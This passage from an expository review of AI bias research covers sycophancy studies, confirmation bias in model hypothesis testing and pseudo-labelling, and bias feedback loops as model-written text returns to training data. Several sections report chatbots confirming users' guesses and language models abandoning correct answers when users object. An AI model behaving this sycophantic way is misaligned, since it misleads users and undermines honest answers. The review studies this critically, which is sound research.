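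Xiao and Yu note that trust in the user, sycophancy or confirmation bias could each explain these losses. When models had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The user's involvement may therefore matter, but the models' hypotheses also differed in content from the user's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that involvement.

Reading contrary evidence did not always help. When told to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis, MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary documents 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. GLM-5 opened them hardly more often, yet its accuracy rose by 30 points. Evidently some models go wrong in choosing what to read, and others in drawing conclusions from it.

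### What agreement does to the user

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) argues that an agreeable chatbot can mislead even a user with no confirmation bias. Suppose a user considers two rules equally likely. Ten triples satisfy the narrow rule, and 100 satisfy the broad one, including those ten. The user proposes the narrow rule, and the chatbot replies with a triple that fits it. If the user assumes the chatbot picked at random from the triples that satisfy the true rule, this triple is ten times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one. The user's belief in the narrow rule should then rise from 50% to 91%, and to 99% after a second such triple.

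The user updated correctly, but on the false assumption that the triples were chosen at random. The chatbot chose them to fit the user's guess, so they are not evidence for it. If the broad rule were true and the chatbot had chosen at random, the first triple would have refuted the narrow rule 90% of the time.

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people, who played a version of Wason's game with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants saw 2-4-6 and then two more triples from the chatbot, and after each one they stated a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

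| How the chatbot chose its triples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot affected participants much as one told to confirm every guess did. Participants who saw random triples found the rule five times as often, and most of those who didn't find it learned to doubt their guess. In another condition, the chatbot was told to praise the participant's thinking, and 11.8% found the rule. Praise did no measurable harm beyond the ordinary chatbot's, which fits the idea that the choice of examples is what misleads people.

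The experiment does not show why the ordinary chatbot chose unhelpful triples. It may have tailored them to the person's guess, or it may have given everyone stock examples such as 8-10-12, which would mislead people in the same way even though the chatbot was not agreeing with them. The task was also short and had little at stake, so the result may not apply to beliefs people care about.

### Where sycophancy comes from

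The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. If raters favour answers that agree with them, those answers will earn higher rewards, and training will make agreement more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formalizes this argument and traces the effect to flaws in the preference data, which can be hard to see. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the training of Olmo 3, in which other models wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers. When a sycophantic model wrote the preferred answers, the student model learned to agree even though the answers looked neutral, and the signal was spread throughout the data.

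Preference training can cause sycophancy, but it may not be the main cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of training. The figures below are averages over the three models.

| Behaviour | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user argues | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
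| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Spares the user's feelings when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. But the title should not be taken to mean that post-training as a whole does not contribute. Training on example answers, which is also part of post-training, produced the largest increases in agreement with opinions and in sparing the user's feelings. Some of those increases may come from the prompts, because the base models had to complete plain text in at least one of the tests.

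Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. They point out that a model changes its answer only when a suggestion outweighs its initial preference for that answer, so a low rate of change can mean either that the suggestion had little influence or that the initial preference was strong. They therefore measured the two separately. The "lead" is log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer), and the "push" is how much the suggestion reduces the lead. If a model starts with a lead of 3 and a suggestion cuts it to 1, the push is 2 and the model keeps its answer. The same push would change the answer if the initial lead were 1.5.

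Across 13 versions of open models, every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. But when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept their answers, and every post-trained version changed its answer more often than its base. The base models tested by Yang and colleagues changed their answers far more often than these did, perhaps because the user's objections in that study included arguments and citations.

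Sycophancy is thus partly inherited and partly created by post-training, and both parts appear only when a user expresses a view. One-sided essays could help explain the inherited part, since a model trained on them learns that support usually follows a stated opinion. Nobody has tested this by removing such essays from a corpus.

### Learning from guessed labels

In machine learning, confirmation bias is a technical term for a network reinforcing its own mistakes by training on labels it guessed. It doesn't involve opinions or users. Because labels are expensive, a developer may label only a few hundred pictures, train a network on them, and let the network guess labels for the rest. The network then trains on its guesses as if they were correct. If it gives a picture of a dog a 60% probability of being a cat and records "cat" as the label, further training pushes that probability towards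 100% and makes the network more likely to label similar dogs as cats.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that networks trained in this simple way overfit to their wrong guesses. They reduced the problem by blending pairs of training pictures and setting a minimum number of truly labelled pictures in every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) finds that the problem gets worse as true labels become scarcer, and that much of the damage probably happens early in training.

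The training procedure itself causes this kind of error, which can occur even when the original pictures and labels are entirely accurate. The errors need not favour any group or view. Training language models on model-written text raises a related problem on a far larger scale.

### Does it belong beside selection and representation bias?

Confirmation bias needs no separate entry, because the case for including it rests on one-sided text, and a skew in what writers say about a subject is already representation bias, here applied to opinions instead of groups of people. People write one-sided text to support their beliefs, and it becomes data like any other. In the rent-control corpus, 90% of the arguments that follow a stated opinion support it. A researcher could measure the skew exactly, as the gap between that share and the share the evidence warrants, and a developer could shrink the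 gap by adding essays that weigh both sides.

The case against is that the other uses of the term concern how a learner or a model handles evidence. Selection and representation bias are skews in a distribution, and a researcher can detect them by counting. But a researcher couldn't find out by counting the corpus that a model tests a guess with 8-10-12 when it should try 1-2-3. That mistake is judged against a good method of inquiry, and what counts as good depends on how the guess relates to the truth. A model could learn from perfectly balanced text and still test its guesses badly, give way to a user who objects, or reinforce its own labelling errors.

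The intervention test points the same way, since each problem responds to a different remedy.

| Problem | Whose belief or guess | Where it arises | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided text | The human author's | The corpus | Text that weighs both sides |
| Poor testing of guesses | The model's | Unsettled | Instructions to seek counterexamples, or fine-tuning on better tests |
| Sycophancy | The user's | Pretraining and post-training; a user's view triggers it | Different example answers and preference data |
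| Errors from guessed labels | The network's, early in training | The training procedure | More true labels |

The case against using one name is stronger. "Confirmation bias" is a useful name for a model's poor handling of its own hypotheses, which is closest to what Wason studied. "Sycophancy" is clearer for agreement with users, and a developer who treats it as confirmation bias may choose the wrong remedy. For example, instructing a model to doubt its first guess could make it more likely to give in when a user objects to a correct answer.

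## Feedback loops: when outputs return to the training data

Measurements of bias amplification have so far compared one model with its own training corpus. If that model's outputs enter a later model's corpus, the later model trains on data that already includes the skew the first one added. Over several models, this feedback loop can make the skew much larger than it was in the original data, even if no single model adds much.

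### Five generations in figures

Suppose that 70% of the doctors in a human-written corpus are men, and that every model multiplies the log-odds of its corpus by 1.25, as sampling at a temperature of 0.8 would. The log-odds start at ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and the first model raises them to 1.06, a share of 74%. If each later model learns only from the previous one's outputs, the second raises them to 1.32, or 79%, and the fifth to 0.85 × 1.25⁵ = 2.59, or 93%.

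Each model raises men's share by only 4 or 5 percentage points over its own training data. A researcher who compared the fifth model with its training data would find a rise from 89% to 93%, although men's share is by then 23 points higher than in the human text.

The outcome is very different if human text stays in the corpus. The table shows men's share of each model's outputs under three rules for building the next corpus.

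| Model | Only the latest outputs | Half original text, half latest outputs | Original text plus all outputs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 78% |
| 4 | 89% | 79% | 80% |
| 5 | 93% | 79% | 81% |
| Long run | 100% | 80% | Still rising, ever more slowly |

When half of each corpus is original, the corpus settles near 75% and the outputs near 80%. Let o be the share in the original text, m the share in the outputs, and a the fraction of the corpus that is original. The corpus then contains a share c = a·o + (1 − a)·m, which rearranges to

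m − o = (m − c) / a.

The total distance from the human text is therefore the last model's own addition divided by the fraction of the text that is original. When half the text is original, an addition of 4.8 points produces a total distance of 9.6 points. If only a fifth were original, the outputs would settle at about 92%.

These figures apply to a single line of models where every model exaggerates by the same factor and in the same direction, new human text stays at 70%, and nobody filters the outputs. The web mixes text from many models, whose skews may partly cancel. The exaggeration factor affects the result most. If it is exactly 1, the share stays at 70%, and if it is below 1, the share drifts towards an even split.

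### When faithful sampling keeps bias stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general version of this result. In their setting, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model to a growing dataset, and a new model trains on all of it. If no model departs from its training data by more than δ, and this error does not grow as the dataset does, the total amplification never exceeds

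δ (m + k) / m.

In the example where half the text is original, one step can add at most about 5 points, so the limit is 10 points, or 80%.

Whether δ is small depends on how the model produces its answers. As in the example of the blurred cooks, a program that always gives the most likely label exaggerates the majority, and that larger skew passes into the next dataset. Taori and Hashimoto contrast this program with one that assigns uncertain labels at random, in the same proportions as the data, which makes many individual mistakes but preserves the proportions.

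Their experiments mostly fit this account. In the first experiment, half the pictures showed dogs, and the model supplied four out of five new labels. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The classifier did not sample its labels, but networks that fit their training data perfectly can behave roughly as if they were sampling.

A second experiment used the collection of activity pictures in which earlier research had found bias amplification for cooking. In activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds the figure was 97%, or 95% when humans supplied half of the new labels. The first model accounted for 20 points of the 27-point increase, and feedback for the other 7. The theorem's limit ruled nothing out here, because doubling the 20-point error puts the limit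 above 100%.

Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences and compared two ways of generating text. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the more likely tokens, while beam search looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. Over 13 rounds in which the model wrote 80% of the new completions, the average number of quotation marks per completion (a sign of repetitive text) rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

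The share of toxic completions fell instead, from 23% in the human text to 14.5% for the first models. With feedback, it stayed at 14.5% under nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5% under beam search. Feedback can therefore also amplify a difference from the data that most people would welcome, in this case lower toxicity.

Training the model for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data, also stabilised beam search. The final model produced 0.8 quotation marks per completion instead of 5.7. But its perplexity on new text, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from 32 to 599, so few developers would want this remedy.

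In all three experiments, the mix of pictures or sentence openings stayed the same from round to round, and the models supplied only the answers. On the web, models also affect which subjects people publish about, and the theorem does not cover that effect.

### Language models trained on their own text

The most recent test on a language model gives mixed evidence that bias compounds. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had the model write replacement biographies at a temperature of 0.9, trained it on those, and repeated the process for five rounds. They prompted the model with either the first 30 tokens of a real biography or three real examples. In one version the same model continued training throughout, and in the other each round restarted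 from an earlier checkpoint.

The researchers measured bias by how much more often the model recognised the right profession for one gender than for the other. They tracked general ability with MMLU, an exam on which guessing scores about 25%. After training on the human biographies, the model had a gender gap of 13.2 and scored 42.1% on MMLU.

| Training and prompts | Gap after round 1 | Gap after round 5 | Exam score after round 5 |
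|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, real openings | 15.8 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Continued, real examples | 16.4 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Restarted, real openings | 17.5 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Restarted, real examples | 16.4 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

In all four versions, the first round of model-written text widened the gap by 3 or 4 points. The next four rounds widened it further in two versions, hardly changed it in the third, and reversed nearly all of the first-round increase in the fourth. The tables give no margins of error, so some of these changes may be noise.

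Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before general performance does. This holds for the first round, when the exam score had barely moved, but is less clear afterwards. In the first version, the gap was almost the same after round 3 as after round 1, while the exam score had fallen from 42.0% to 35.5%. The researchers also cite falling perplexity as a sign that the models were otherwise improving, but they computed it on each round's own training text, and model-written text is easier to predict.

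Political lean has also shifted over generations of retraining. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model wrote a synthetic version of every article, the next model trained on those versions, and so on for ten generations. A classifier judged 46.8% of articles by the original GPT-2 to be right-leaning. That share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation.

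Two features of the design make this result hard to interpret. The models generated text deterministically, so the experiment includes the kind of sharpening that Taori and Hashimoto found unstable. The classifier was also trained on real news, while the later articles were barely readable, and a political label means little for such text. For example, the classifier gave a 58% probability of being right-leaning to a tenth-generation article that consists largely of the words "the president" repeated.

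In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues started with only centrist articles and kept 10% of the real articles in every round. The share of centrist outputs still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, which they describe as amplification that keeping original data did not prevent. But the original articles were all centrist, so every generation was less skewed than they were. Later generations came closer to matching the original data but did not amplify its skew in the sense of exceeding it.

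### Bias amplification and model collapse

Model collapse is the progressive loss of rare content when models train repeatedly on the outputs of earlier models. Its basic cause is chance. Suppose that one in 1,000 stories about engineers is set in a lighthouse, and that a model matches this rate exactly. A batch of 1,000 new stories from the model will contain no lighthouse 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the next model learns only from a batch with no lighthouse, it and later models may never use that setting again.

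This kind of collapse can happen without any average change in bias. If many developers ran the same chain, some would lose the lighthouse stories and others would gain more by chance, but the average would stay at one in 1,000. Common groups are at much less risk of disappearing. If women are 20% of the engineers in batches of 1,000 stories, a faithful chain would take about 1,000 generations on average to reach either no women or only women.

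Amplification can also occur without collapse. A model might use "he" for engineers more often than its training data does, while still producing all the unusual names, plots and settings found in that data. A developer who checked only for variety or fluency would miss the increase in bias.

Proskurina and colleagues found something close to each case. With restarts and real openings, the gender gap ended 4.7 points wider, while the exam score fell by only 3 points. With continued training and real examples, the exam score fell to the level of guessing, but the gap ended almost where it began. A model that has lost most of its abilities may also have lost the associations behind its bias.

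Wang and colleagues looked for separate causes of the changes in political lean and text quality inside GPT-2. Weight changes in 3,243 of 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in political lean, and weight changes in 1,033 correlated with changes in text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 364 expected if the groups were unrelated, so the overlap is consistent with separate mechanisms. The analysis is correlational and does not show that those neurons caused either change.

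Keeping original data helps with both collapse and amplification. It reintroduces rare content that a batch of outputs happened to miss, which counters collapse, and it pulls the average back towards the human text in every round, which counters amplification. In the first political experiment, keeping 10% of the real articles prevented the decline in text quality and left 41.9% of the outputs right-leaning after ten generations. Keeping all earlier datasets gave 42.7%. Both figures are well below the peak of 67.6%, but still above the one-third in the human articles. Keeping original data can at best return the chain to the bias of the first corpus, because the original data contains that bias.

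### Images, and the contrary result

The most severe outcome comes from chains of image models. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained each classifier in a sequence on labels from the previous one, and each generator on images from the previous one. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the two loops together reduced accuracy by 15% and completely erased the minority group. Bias could also develop from initially balanced datasets.

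Wyllie and colleagues reduced these effects by selecting training examples so that each group remained represented. This does more than slow the loop, because the developer chooses the proportions instead of keeping those in the data. They also describe how a group can become underrepresented without synthetic data. If a system works badly for a group, its members may stop using it, and the next dataset will contain fewer of them.

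In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) expected amplification but mostly did not find it. They took two collections of captioned images, the larger with about 2.8 million images, and replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the images with ones that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. They then trained new models to match images with text or to write captions, and tested them for bias by gender, age, ethnicity and skin tone.

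In the models that match pictures with text, the gap between age groups widened steadily on one test as generated pictures replaced real ones. The gender gap narrowed on two tests, one skin tone gap stayed the same, and half of the comparisons showed no clear pattern. One captioning model revealed more about skin tone as the share of generated pictures rose, with its leakage score increasing from 1.1 to 3.1. The other model's score started and ended at 2.2.

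Chen and colleagues suggest that the original pictures may already have been as skewed as the generated ones. One of their test sets contains 7,466 pictures of men and 3,314 of women. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces, which would leave a new model less to learn about gender or age. A later generator that drew clear faces might not have this benefit.

The captions probably affected the result of Chen's experiment too, because reusing the original ones held much of the content fixed. Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification when they used the training captions as prompts, because those captions often state a person's gender. People who post generated pictures online often write shorter prompts and leave more of the content to the model. Chen's experiment also covers only one round of replacement, so it is good evidence that generated data need not amplify bias, but not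 that bias would stay stable over more rounds.

A model's rewriting can also weaken a pattern in text. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, had Llama 2 write new versions of Wikipedia articles from their titles and first 256 words. In the originals, phrases that specify gender, such as "female nurse" or "male nurse", were slightly more common for occupations with more women, and this link was even weaker in the new versions.

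### How much of the web models have written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, provide the best current estimate of how common AI text is on the web. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. AI-text detectors make mistakes, so the researchers used two and estimated the error rates from texts of known origin and from pages older than ChatGPT. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited, with an uncertainty of less than one percentage point either way.

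| Pages in August 2026 | Share with model-written or model-edited text |
|---|---|
| All | 24% |
| English only | 33% |
| No English | 17% |
| .com addresses | 30% |
| .edu and .gov addresses | 6% |
| Most linked-to sites | 12% |
| Least linked-to sites | 28% |

The overall share grew by 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These figures count both old and new pages in each snapshot, so the share among new pages is probably higher. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the firm Graphite in which the share among new English articles rose sharply at first, then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. The overall share can keep rising while the share among new articles stays level, because new pages keep accumulating.

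The share of model-generated text in a training corpus may differ from the estimated quarter of pages, because pages vary in length, the estimate includes human text that a model only revised, and developers filter what they collect. Filters could lower the share by favouring well-linked sites, or raise it by favouring polished, Wikipedia-like prose, as educational-quality classifiers do.

At the current level of synthetic text, the feedback loop would add little bias in the invented example about doctors. If 24% of every corpus came from the latest model and the rest stayed at 70% men, the outputs would settle at about 76% men, compared with 74% for the first model alone. The effect would grow as the share of original text shrank. Developers also train models directly on other models' answers during post-training, as with Olmo 3, and the share of synthetic text can be far higher there than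 on the web.

### People as part of the loop

A model's bias can also return to the data through people who act on its advice. Marin-Llobet and colleagues summarise hiring experiments by Kyra Wilson and others, published in 2025 as *No Thoughts Just AI*. Participants used a language model's recommendations to choose between candidates. When the model was moderately biased, they copied its racial preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted only when the bias was extreme and obvious.

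If an employer trained the next system on these choices, it would learn the old system's preferences from what looked like human judgement. Removing all model-written text from the data would not prevent this, because people made the choices.

However, people who copy a bias exactly do not enlarge it. The bias would persist from one system to the next, but it would grow only if another step, such as training the new model, enlarged it. The participants resisted extreme bias, which suggests that people might even slow its growth once it became obvious. A moderate bias could still do considerable harm without growing, because it would affect every hiring decision made with the system.

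### Do biases compound with each new model?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues combine these points and conclude that biases "compound across generations", so that each new model is more distorted than the last. Their argument depends on several steps, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model's outputs are more skewed than its corpus | Observed in some models and settings; others copy or reverse the skew |
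| Model-written text reaches the web | Observed at scale |
| That text enters the corpora of new models | Very likely, but the amount after filtering is uncertain |
| Training on it increases the skew | Observed in small models, with mixed results over several rounds |
| People adopt a system's bias | Observed in hiring experiments |
| Their decisions train later systems | Inferred |
| The whole loop has made commercial models more biased | Inferred |

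Assistants write much of the model-written text online, and post-training changes their skews, which weakens the first link. In Olmo 3, post-training multiplied the odds of a female character by about 3.1. Suppose post-training had the same effect on an assistant whose training corpus had women as 22% of engineers. Women would be 47% of the engineers in its stories. If those stories made up 24% of the next corpus, women's share of engineers would rise from 22% to 28%. The loop would reduce the original skew, although repeated rounds could eventually make women the majority.

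As further support, Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite studies in which newer models show more bias than older ones. Some results fit that pattern, such as the hiring game in which newer models tended to separate invented groups more strongly. But developers change the size, data and post-training of their models at the same time, and any of these could explain the increase. Visokay and colleagues also estimate that the web contained almost no model-written text before 2022, so feedback through the web cannot explain trends among the earliest models in these comparisons.

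Researchers could test for feedback directly by training identical models on Common Crawl text from 2021, on Common Crawl text from 2026, and on the 2026 text without the pages that detectors flag as machine-generated. If the model trained on all of the 2026 text were more biased than the other two, feedback would be a likely cause. Researchers would need to use several random seeds for each corpus and check that removing the flagged pages had not also changed the mix of topics and languages.
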